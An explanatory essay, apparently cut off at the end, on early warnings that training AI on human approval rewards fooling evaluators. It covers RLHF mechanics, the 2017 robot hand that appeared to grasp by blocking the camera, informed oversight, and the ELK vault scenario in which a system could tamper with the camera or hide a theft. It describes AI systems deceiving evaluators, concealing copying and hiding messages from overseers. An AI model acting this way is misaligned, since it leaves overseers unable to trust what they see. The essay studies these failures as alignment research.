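# Early warnings that training AI on human approval rewards fooling the evaluator

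## How training on human approval works and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of their behaviour. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that the actions that earned more reward become more likely. Its early successes came in domains such as video games, where a programmer can use the game's score as the reward. In RLHF the reward comes from people, who compare two things the system did and pick the one they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method its standard form in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2023 it was the main way of fine-tuning large language models before release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's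 flaws by Casper, Davies and colleagues.

The trouble with such a reward is easy to state. Approval earns it, and people sometimes approve of things that only look good.

### Why anyone trains on approval

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express "the egg is scrambled" in those terms. A programmer can write a rough approximation, but the system may then get a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is called reward hacking, and there were many cases before RLHF. In a video game, a boat circled and hit the same target again and again for points. A summarising model trained on ROUGE, an automatic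 score of word overlap with a reference summary, wrote high-scoring summaries that people could barely read.

A system can also learn by imitating a person who demonstrates the behaviour. This method fails when no person can perform the task, for instance because the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's.

The 2017 team's showpiece was training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compares this with a reward that staff wrote by hand in two hours, which multiplied a backward-roll term by a weighted mix of height and two smaller terms. The hand-written reward also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one. The result supports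 the method, though it is more a demonstration than a measurement, because it involved only one robot and the researchers supplied the feedback themselves.

### The loop, step by step

1. The *policy* acts. The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that turns what it observes into actions or text.
2. A person, the *evaluator*, compares two samples of its behaviour. In 2017 these were video clips of one to two seconds. The evaluator could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair dropped out of the data.
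3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the evaluator's choices. It assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and the fitting procedure adjusts those numbers until they account for the comparisons so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The changed policy behaves differently, which supplies new samples to compare.

The reward model reduces the amount of human feedback that training requires. A policy may need thousands of hours of practice, more than people can watch. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment and relied on the reward model for the rest. On their eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training with the true reward.

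The loop is the same for language models, except that an evaluator compares two answers to a prompt. Developers usually also add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, the model often ends up producing nonsensical text.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison yields one bit, "this one rather than that one", and reinforcement learning needs a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects them. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the predicted rewards of two clips, each summed over the length of the clip. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1 is

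$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

With summed rewards of 2 and 1, this gives $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

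Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from the evaluator's choices. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the evaluator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picked clip 1 and 1.31 if the evaluator picked clip 2. Training lowers the total penalty over all comparisons, which raises the predicted reward of clips that people keep choosing.

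Evaluators make mistakes, and the 2017 version allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. That lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95, even when one option is much better than the other. Under this assumption, mistakes favour neither option.

### Two places where approval and quality come apart

Training on human approval involves three quantities, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. *True quality* ($R^*$) is whether the system did the task as intended, regardless of what anyone believes. *Human judgement* ($R^{\text{human}}$) is what an actual evaluator concludes, often in a hurry. The *reward model's prediction* ($R^{\text{train}}$) approximates that judgement, and it is the only one of the three that the policy is trained on. The evaluator can misjudge true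 quality, and the reward model can mispredict the evaluator's judgement.

**Reward-model error** occurs when the reward model gives a high score to something that people would reject if they saw it. Christiano and colleagues produced an example in the game Pong by gathering all the human comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal. In some runs the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. People would have rated this play poorly, but they were no longer being asked for feedback. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue during training.

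The standard remedy is to collect fresh comparisons. When the policy starts producing behaviour that the reward model overrates, evaluators see samples of it and reject them, and the next fit lowers the score. But Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model is typically inaccurate on outputs unlike those it was fitted to, and the policy will learn to produce such outputs. Errors can also become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives for people to choose between. Both problems are about getting the right samples in front of an evaluator. Once the evaluator sees a sample, their verdict moves the reward model's score in the right direction.

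**Evaluator error** is approval of something bad, which pushes training in the wrong direction. Suppose an answer with an invented statistic beats an honest answer in four out of five comparisons because few evaluators look the number up. The Bradley–Terry fit will then score the answer with the invented statistic higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Collecting fifty thousand comparisons instead of fifty makes the estimate of this gap more precise. The reward model then predicts human judgement better, but it still rewards the fabrication.

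The 2017 safeguards do not help in this case. The 10% allowance for slips makes it slightly worse, because some of the votes for the honest answer now count as random noise and the misleading answer's fitted lead grows to $\ln 5$, about 1.61. The team also trained several reward models and sent evaluators the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If evaluators consistently fall for the same trick, the models will tend to agree about it, and the pair is unlikely to be sent to evaluators.

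A different kind of feedback can help, for example from evaluators with more time, more expertise or a better view. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2017 announcement that the method can do no better than the evaluator's sense of what looks right, and gave the example of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

Casper and colleagues divide the weaknesses of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. The tractable ones include mistakes caused by haste or inattention, and partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what happened. The fundamental ones include the fact that people can be misled and their evaluations gamed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. Giving evaluators more time may not be enough, since one finding they cite is that evaluators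 of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

The two errors also have different consequences after training. Wen and colleagues argue that fooling only the reward model is less harmful, since people who recognise a bad output can refuse to use it. They can't do this if the output fools them too. Wen and colleagues add that fooling people is harder to learn. The policy is trained on the reward model's imitation of human judgement, so a trick has to work on the imitation and then also work on people. There is reason to expect that some tricks will, because the reward model learned from the same people and picks up their weaknesses. If people overrate confident prose, for example, a faithful imitation of them will too. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how often such tricks fool people.

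### Paid annotators and ordinary users

"Human feedback" comes from two groups with different weaknesses. *Annotator feedback* comes from people a developer pays to judge outputs, usually under instructions. Annotators paid per item have a reason to hurry. *User feedback* comes from people using the product, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users know what they wanted, which annotators have to guess, but nobody has asked users to check facts, and they have a stake in the conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Because the buttons record whether someone liked an answer, they are poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

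### What had changed by 2026

Few developers of leading language models now rely on human comparisons alone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two other sources of reward besides RLHF. *Verifiable rewards* come from automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical result with a known solution. *Rubric-based rewards* come from a language model that judges the answer on each of several explicit criteria. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but the reward then depends heavily on how good the judge is.

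Recent models mix these in different proportions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers replaced the conventional reward model with the network in training, which grades outputs itself using rubrics. They trained its grading with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another language model, describes a method closer to the one from 2017. A reasoning model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and its confidence is converted into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which serves as the reward. The developers also give zero reward to answers with fabricated citations or overconfident claims. Both are familiar ways for an answer to look better than it is, and the developers evidently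 thought a general judgement of quality would not reliably catch them.

OpenAI also uses AI graders, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which describes language models that read transcripts and produce scores for the reward. But human ratings are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

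Checking outputs against known answers or using AI graders changes where evaluation can go wrong. A check against a known answer isn't affected by how persuasive the reasoning sounds, so it removes much of the room for evaluator error on such tasks, although a test suite covers only what its writer thought to test. An AI grader is another kind of reward model. It can overrate outputs that people would reject, and it can miss the same flaws that people miss, especially if human preferences shaped it.

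### Two predictions

Warnings about training on approval make one of two claims, and evidence for one is easily taken for evidence for the other.

- **The weaker prediction:** training on approval selects for misleading appearances, because behaviour that looks good to the evaluator earns reward whether or not it is good.
- **The stronger prediction:** sufficiently capable models will come to understand how their behaviour is graded and will knowingly play to whoever grades it, even against the grader's intent.

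The researcher Ajeya Cotra's name for the behaviour in the stronger prediction is "playing the training game".

The weaker prediction does not require the policy to understand its evaluators. The 2017 policies received simulator observations and predicted rewards, with no description of the evaluators or what they could see. If a policy happens to produce a behaviour that evaluators overrate, training makes that behaviour more common. An experiment can test this by measuring approval and true quality before and after training and checking whether approval rises faster. The same measurement cannot establish the stronger prediction, because a policy that stumbled on a flattering style could produce the same numbers as one that worked out what its grader likes. To distinguish them, researchers need evidence about what the model represents about its grading, or about how its behaviour changes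 when the grader changes.

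## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp, 2017

The best-known early case of evaluator error comes from the 2017 project at OpenAI and DeepMind. One of its simulated robots was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the evaluators' screen.

### How long the evaluators looked

The project relied on very brief human judgements. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the average answer took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took half an hour to five hours of human time per experiment. The 900 comparisons used to train the backflip took under four seconds each on average.

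The team used such short clips for efficiency. They found that longer clips were more useful individually but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the team tried to pick the shortest clip for which this held. This was a sensible use of people's time, but it meant that behaviour had to look right for only a second or two. The method also never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert with human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this was because short clips of the game were confusing.

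The instructions told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. Contractors could click "can't tell" to decline a comparison. In one task the robot had to balance a pendulum that often left the screen, and the instructions warned contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers. They also said that an upright pendulum in view was better than one out of view. Rules like these protect the data when evaluators know they are missing something, but an evaluator who wrongly believes the hand is holding the ball has no reason to click "can't tell".

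### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI described the grasping case in two sentences and one animation in its June 2017 announcement. The robot placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI presented this as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators". In response, the team added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge.

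Depth is what a single camera loses. Put the camera at the origin, looking along the $z$ axis. A point at $(x, y, z)$ then appears on the screen at

$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{f x}{z}, \frac{f y}{z}\right),$$

where $f$ is a constant of the lens. Only the ratios $x/z$ and $y/z$ matter, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same spot. Suppose a ball sits 2 metres away and 0.4 metres to the right, which gives a ratio of 0.2. A hand that is 1.5 metres away and 0.3 metres to the right also gives 0.2. Hand and ball coincide on the screen with half a metre of air between them. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI published no dimensions.)

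The hand has to match the ball's position in three dimensions and close its fingers properly to grasp it, but only has to match its position in two dimensions to appear to grasp it. The one remaining clue is the hand's apparent size, which is a third larger at 1.5 metres from the camera than at 2. But an evaluator who has never seen this robot has little idea how large its hand should look, and has about four seconds to decide.

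### How trial and error could find the trick

OpenAI did not publish the training history, so what follows is a reconstruction. It assumes the grasping task worked like the robot tasks in Christiano and colleagues' paper.

At first the policy moves the hand at random. No clip shows a grasp, so evaluators pick the one where the hand seems closer to the ball. The reward model is trained on these choices, but its inputs are the simulator's measurements of the robot and its surroundings and the robot's actions, rather than the video. It learns that certain positions of the hand relative to the ball tend to win comparisons. Many of these positions lie on the line from the camera to the ball, because from there the hand covers the ball on the screen. The camera's location therefore affects the reward, even though it isn't one of the model's inputs.

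Reinforcement learning makes those positions more common. They are also far easier to reach than a real grasp, which requires fine control of the fingers. A clumsy attempt to grasp the ball may knock it away, which looks worse than holding the hand still in front of it. So evaluators prefer the still hand, and the reward model raises its score further.

If the policy does find a real grasp, evaluators who can't tell it from the hovering hand will choose each about half the time. The Bradley–Terry fit will then give the two nearly the same reward, so training won't push the policy to switch. If the false solution is easier to find, equal ratings are enough for the policy to learn it. This is a weaker condition than in the example of the invented statistic, where evaluators preferred the bad answer.

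None of these steps requires the policy to represent a person or intend anything. If the camera were moved after training, a policy trained this way would keep putting the hand in front of the old camera position, and the gap would be visible from the new angle. A policy that tracked its evaluators' view would move the hand to match. OpenAI reported no such test, but the policies in the paper had no information about the camera, so they could not have adjusted to it.

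*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reaches the same conclusion. It counts the case as deception but attributes it to the structure of the training, and notes that the system was not explicitly aware of the evaluator. The survey uses "deception" broadly to cover systematically causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, so a policy can deceive people in this sense without knowing that they exist. The grasping case therefore supports the weaker prediction but not the stronger one.

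### How much the record can bear

The published evidence is thin. OpenAI did not say how many times the team trained the robot, how many of those runs ended in the trick, how many comparisons they used, whether the evaluators were contractors or researchers, or how anyone noticed the trick. It also reported no results from training with the white lines in place. The only published animation of the trick already shows the lines, either because the team may have replayed an old policy in the new scene or because the behaviour may have persisted for a while after the lines were added.

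Christiano and colleagues never mention a grasping task in the 2017 paper, so it doesn't fill these gaps. Its last appendix reproduces the contractors' instructions for eight robot tasks. The closest to grasping is Reacher, in which a green dot on a robot arm has to get close to a red dot. The 700 comparisons and the three-to-five-second answers therefore describe the project in general, not the grasping case.

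*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent collection of such stories, also adds nothing about the robot hand and lists only OpenAI's announcement as a source for it. The paper gathers 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. Dharna, Lu and colleagues issued a public call for submissions, approached some researchers directly, and obtained new material for 16 of the 26.

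The evaluators' preferences alone do not prove that they were fooled. They were choosing between two clips, and someone could prefer a hovering hand to a flailing one while knowing that neither had hold of the ball. The team's decision to add depth cues is better evidence, because it suggests that people were misjudging the scene. If evaluators had been able to see the gap between hand and ball, the team could have collected more comparisons instead and waited for the reward model to improve. But nobody has published the evaluators' answers, so this remains an inference.

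The case shows that the weaker prediction can come true with human evaluators, even in a project that was not trying to produce it, but not how often this happens. The project's other results suggest that such tricks were not pervasive. On the paper's eight robot tasks, the researchers could measure the true reward separately, and a policy that was fooling its evaluators on a large scale should have scored badly on it. Most policies trained on human feedback did nearly as well as those trained on error-free answers from a program. A human comparison was between 50% and 100% as useful as one from the program, depending on the task, and more useful on one task. However, each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers had altered the tasks in a way that matters here.

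### Torque, and the endless rallies in Pong

The standard versions of these robot tasks subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties. Torque is not visible on video, so a person comparing clips cannot express a preference about it, and a reward that included it would not represent what evaluators want.

This was a fair test of whether the method can recover a goal that people can judge, but it also limits what the good results show, because the researchers had removed a part of the reward that evaluators could not see. Had they left the penalties in, the comparisons would have carried almost no information about torque, and the policy could have used any amount of force as long as the movement looked good. On a physical robot, that could wear out or break the motors. The researchers caught this before training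 because torque appeared explicitly in the reward function they were replacing. The grasping task presumably had no such formula to check, and evaluators thought they could see the misleading quantity, which was distance from the camera.

The long rallies in Pong, which resulted from collecting comparisons only at the start of training, are a different kind of failure. A program, not a person, supplied those comparisons by reading the game's true score, so no human was fooled. The comparisons were correct, but the reward model trained on them was wrong.

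Christiano and colleagues attribute the error to changes in the situations a policy encounters as it learns. In Pong, a beginner plausibly loses most points, so the early comparisons would mostly contain information about losing. By the time the policy could sustain a rally, it was encountering situations that those comparisons did not cover.

Continuing the feedback corrects this, but the team collected comparisons less often as training went on. After training had run twice as long, they gathered about half as many per unit of time, so behaviour that emerges late gets less scrutiny than behaviour that emerges early.

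Neither remedy would have fixed the other problem. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the reward model's high scores for a hovering hand, and clearer graphics would not have helped with Pong, where the judge already had the exact score.

### How the story changed in the retelling

The case has become a standard example, and later accounts tend to state it a little more firmly than the original did. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator" by hovering between the camera and the object. Their term "specification gaming" covers much the same behaviour as reward hacking. The article reproduces the animation of a simulated hand hovering near a yellow ball on a platform and credits it to the 2017 paper, which does not contain the case. Two of the article's co-authors,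 Jan Leike and Shane Legg, had worked on the original project, but it adds no new data.

Krakovna and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the human feedback from a reward model's failure to generalise, and they place the robot hand in the first group. They also say that more feedback can correct attempts to exploit an inaccurate reward model. This remedy suits a failure to generalise, as in Pong, but it would have helped with the robot hand only if the evaluators also got a better view.

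Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a claw that should have grabbed a ball and that "mistakenly received high reward from human supervisors". The phrase is a simplification, because in this method the reward comes from the reward model, and OpenAI published no reward figures. They cite the case to show that human feedback can produce reward hacking even in simple environments. They introduce situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including how its supervisors will react, only afterwards, and are careful not to present the robot hand as an instance of it.

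According to *AI Deception*, the robot "had never actually touched the ball". OpenAI made the weaker claim that the robot only appeared to be grasping, and a hand can touch a ball without grasping it. A short animation also can't show what happened over a whole training run.

Dharna and colleagues add that people watched from a single perspective and that the robot never learned the fine motor skills for handling objects. Both are reasonable readings of the original. But they also describe a person judging whether the robot was holding the object, when evaluators actually chose the better of two clips. This makes the deception sound more complete, because a yes-or-no verdict would show directly that the evaluator believed it was. They also use the strongest language, writing that optimisation can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees". Their abstract lists "bypassing human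 oversight on physical manipulation tasks", presumably with this case in mind. They quote OpenAI's account in full, so a careful reader can see how little OpenAI claimed, but someone who read only the abstract might think the robot knew it had an overseer.

These changes are small and don't alter the core of the story. "Fool" and "trick" are natural words for what happened to the evaluators. They become misleading when someone takes them to describe what was happening inside the policy, and then cites the case as an early example of a machine deliberately performing for its evaluator.

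### Why white lines were enough

The white lines gave evaluators a visual reference for judging how far the hand was from the ball. The learning algorithm and the reward model stayed the same. With the lines in view, people should prefer a real attempt to a hovering hand, and the same loop that had reinforced the trick would then train it away. OpenAI said that this addressed "this particular problem", a suitably narrow claim.

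The remedy depended on someone noticing the trick, and the training data could not have revealed it. A successful trick wins comparisons, so by the only measure that training used, the robot was improving. Someone had to check the behaviour in another way, which is easy in a simulation because a researcher can rotate the camera or read off the distance between hand and ball. The team also had to work out that depth was the missing cue and be able to add it to every clip. They controlled the simulated scene, so drawing a few lines took almost no effort.

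A second camera would have been another option, though like any improvement to the view, it would have ruled out only the tricks that depended on what it revealed. A hand that covers the ball from two different directions has to be at the ball or very close to it, so it can't be hovering half a metre away. But evaluators still couldn't have seen whether the fingers had a firm grip or were merely touching the surface, so a policy could still earn approval for contact that would fail as soon as the robot tried to lift anything.

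This problem is manageable when researchers can inspect the scene themselves and keep fixing it. It is much harder when they have no independent way to check and do not know what the evaluators are missing. Others later explored that situation through a thought experiment about a vault with a blocked camera and through a numerical model of the blocked view.

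## Two thought experiments: the copied artwork and the blocked camera, 2016 to 2021

The worry about rewarding signs of success is older than RLHF. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using that recognition to reward more powerful machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that such machines would produce only the signs, for instance by filling space with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a good recogniser would not mistake those for people. He was in effect promising to eliminate reward-model error, but evaluator error would remain, because people also smile about things they have misunderstood.

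Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, explored that remaining problem in two thought experiments, the second with colleagues. In both, the overseer pays attention and the reward follows the overseer's judgement, but the system can still earn reward for bad behaviour because the overseer lacks a piece of information.

### The copied artwork

Christiano's "The informed oversight problem" (March 2016) describes an agent that earns reward for original art. The overseer rates each painting by looking at it. Copying is easier than inventing, and the overseer may miss it, because a painting doesn't show whether somebody else painted it first and no overseer has seen every painting.

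Suppose, using invented numbers, that the overseer gives 1 to a painting that looks both good and original, and 0 to anything else. If attempts at original work score 1 three times in ten, and copies of little-known paintings score 1 nine times in ten, the expected reward is 0.3 for attempting original work and 0.9 for copying. Training will favour copying, even though the overseer does not want copies.

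OpenAI could help the evaluators of its grasping robot by improving the image they saw. A better image would not help the overseer in the painting example, who can already see every brushstroke but does not know where the painting came from.

Christiano stated the problem as a game between two agents. Agent $A$ receives an input $x$ and produces an output $y$. Agent $B$, the overseer, looks at both and returns a reward $B(x, y)$. Training searches for a version of $A$ that earns a high reward. But the overseer cares about a different quantity, $U(x, y)$, which is high for an original painting and low for a copy. The task is to design the reward so that $A$ scores as high on $U$ as its abilities allow.

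*Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, gives a condition under which an ordinary reward would be enough. The overseer's reward has to be an "efficient estimate" of $U$ relative to $A$. Roughly, this means that $A$ cannot use anything it has worked out to predict where the overseer's estimate is too high. An agent that has copied a painting can make that prediction, so the condition fails.

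### Why a more capable overseer can still miss it

The Arbital entry explains that the problem may persist even when the overseer is more capable than the agent. While choosing an output, the agent may have thoughts that the overseer never has, and the output may not reveal them.

One of the entry's examples uses a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves the puzzle but hands over only part of its solution, and the overseer wants to know whether that part belongs to some complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, perhaps faster than the agent, but most of the solutions it finds will not match that part, so its greater skill helps little.

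In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the pixels, but cannot tell which pictures contain one. It therefore has to give both kinds the same score, which either rewards the agent for hidden messages or fails to reward it for leaving them out.

A commenter on the Arbital page pointed out that the overseer can demand the rest of the Sudoku solution as proof that the agent's fragment is good, but there is no short proof that a cat picture contains no hidden message. There is only a short proof that it does contain one, which is to reveal the message. Similarly, an agent could prove that it had copied a painting by pointing to the original, but it has no comparable way to prove that a painting is new.

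The overseer therefore needs the agent to provide evidence against its own work, but the current reward gives the agent no reason to do so.

### Looking inside the agent

One remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent produced the painting. This is feasible for some designs, such as an agent that looks up paintings in an external memory, where the overseer can check which ones it retrieved. But a neural network can also store features of existing paintings in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and these contain no readable list of sources. According to Arbital, inspecting an agent's thinking requires the overseer to understand something about how that agent is built.

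Christiano also considered rewarding the agent for explaining itself. According to William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, the agent would produce an action together with an explanation, and its reward would be the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation was. But the agent can still gain by concealing something when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. If admitting to a copy lowers the evaluation by 1 point, for example, the agent earns more reward by hiding the copy whenever the admission would earn less than 1 point for informativeness. The developer could raise the bonus for informativeness, but the commenter on the Arbital page mentions that a large bonus rewards the agent for choosing actions that have a lot to explain, whether or not they are good actions.

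Saunders offered a remedy of his own that needs no view inside the agent. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, considers an agent that writes critical essays using a library so large that the overseer can check only a small fraction of the books. The overseer checks a random handful. If it catches the agent plagiarising, it imposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of catching it. Suppose that plagiarism earns 1 point when it goes unnoticed and that the overseer notices it once in a thousand times. With a penalty of 2,000 points, the expected reward for plagiarism is

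$$0.999 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 2000 \approx -1,$$

which is worse than handing in nothing. Saunders took the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment has to be more severe the less certain it is.

The scheme works only if the overseer has some chance of detecting the offence and a usable estimate of that chance. Saunders also found that the scheme would distort the agent's choice of topics. An agent trying to avoid accidental plagiarism would choose to write about an obscure blog post over Shakespeare, because so many books about Shakespeare already exist. The agent would also gain by making any violation harder to find.

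A further assumption, which matters more for how trained systems behave, is that the agent takes the penalty into account before ever receiving it. A system that learns by trial and error learns from the rewards it gets. If the chance of a penalty were one in a thousand each time, it could plagiarise 500 times and still have a 61% chance of never being penalised, and training would reinforce plagiarism all that time. An agent that understood how it was graded could calculate the expected penalty in advance. But the stronger prediction is about agents with that kind of understanding, and such an agent could presumably also work out when the overseer is unable to check.

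### Approval-directed agents

Informed oversight mattered to Christiano partly because an earlier proposal of his relied on a capable overseer. In December 2014 he suggested building *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent, which he called Arthur, estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Nobody has to specify a goal for Arthur, which Christiano saw as a safety advantage. He expected Arthur to do a mediocre job if Hugh rated actions carelessly, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it against everybody's wishes.

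The design also removes one reason to manipulate the overseer. Suppose taking action X would cause Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that maximised the score it ends up with would take X, because the 0.2 increase outweighs the 0.1 difference. Arthur compares Hugh's ratings of the two actions and takes Y.

This prevents Arthur from inflating ratings through its own actions, but it doesn't correct ratings that are wrong to begin with. If Hugh cannot tell a copy from an original, Arthur will expect the same rating for both. For this reason, Arbital calls informed oversight "a serious obstacle" to approval-directed agents.

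Christiano knew from the start that Hugh might approve of some actions because he didn't understand them. He proposed making the overseer more capable as the agent became more capable, by giving Hugh copies of the current AI system as assistants. The copied artwork shows that the overseer has to know everything the agent knows that bears on whether the action is good, even if the overseer has better general abilities.

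He later noted that he no longer thought informed oversight was the most serious problem. But his plan for training increasingly capable agents still required a solution to it.

Participants in online discussions of the problem suggested to Christiano that Hugh should reject whatever he doesn't understand. This is a good suggestion for safety, but Christiano replied that it would mean giving up a lot. In an interview he gave the example of an AI system that recommends a particle accelerator design based on a physics argument nobody can follow. The overseer can refuse, and so forgo every design that works for reasons people haven't grasped, or approve the design and see how it turns out. Christiano expected competition to push developers towards judging by results, because those who refused would fall behind.

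But judging an agent by results brings back the original difficulty. If an agent must protect a computer network and earns reward whenever no attack seems to have occurred, it can earn that reward by preventing attacks or by misleading the attack detector.

### Getting what you measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extends this worry from a single overseer to a whole society. Its first half, "You get what you measure", begins with the example of a voter called Bob. Trial and error can teach someone how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether she deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well.

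The essay gives other examples of this difference. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty is easier than increasing their knowledge. People already pursue the measurable goal too often. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies against any target that gives quick feedback.

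He expects the measurements to stop reflecting what they were meant to measure. Police forces, for instance, would first reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. Eventually they would do this by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and giving citizens a false sense of security. Investors would be surrounded by advisers who persuade them that their money is having an impact when it isn't.

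People would notice some of this and improve the measurements, much as OpenAI noticed the hovering hand and added white lines. The essay's distinctive claim is that such repairs will stop working. As the systems become more complex, repairing them becomes too hard for human reasoning and has to rely on trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and Christiano grants that there would be "legitimate arguments" about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

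*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this scenario is likely enough to worry about. Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, but the scenario assumes that this gap will be much larger for machine learning than for people and the institutions they build. Christiano gives a reason to expect this, which is that trial and error needs quick feedback. He does not estimate how large the gap will be, and it would shrink if AI systems also became good at helping people understand things.

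The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection, treating the scenario as a principal–agent problem, in which a person delegates work to somebody whose interests differ from their own. Economists measure the resulting loss as "agency rents". Hanson argues that the scenario implies extremely high rents and that the economic literature gives strong evidence against them. His objection has force where an agent enriches itself at its employer's expense, but less in the police example, because a society could spend a great deal on feeling safe without any agent collecting much rent.

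The essay is a forecast and reports no experiments. It adds a reason to expect evaluator error to become harder to correct over time. The argument does not require any system to understand that people are measuring it. Christiano discusses systems that seek influence for themselves only in the second half, as a separate danger.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021) made the problem precise enough for people to propose solutions and try to break them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's research organisation.

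The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many devices for stopping robbers for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a *predictor*, a network that receives the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good. The system learns to predict their judgements, searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video should win their approval.

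Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video. A sequence that keeps the diamond safe produces a video of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture while a robber takes the real one. Judging by the video therefore gives the search no basis for favouring the sequence that keeps the diamond safe.

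More cameras would help, as a second camera might have helped with the grasping robot. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but advise against relying on them, because the number that is enough for today's system may be too few for one that can carry out more sophisticated plans. They also consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

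Their alternative is to extract the information that the overseer lacks from the predictor. To predict the video correctly after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor must in some way take the tampering into account. Otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. So the information exists somewhere inside the predictor, and the report calls the problem of getting it out *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

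### Two reporters with the same training score

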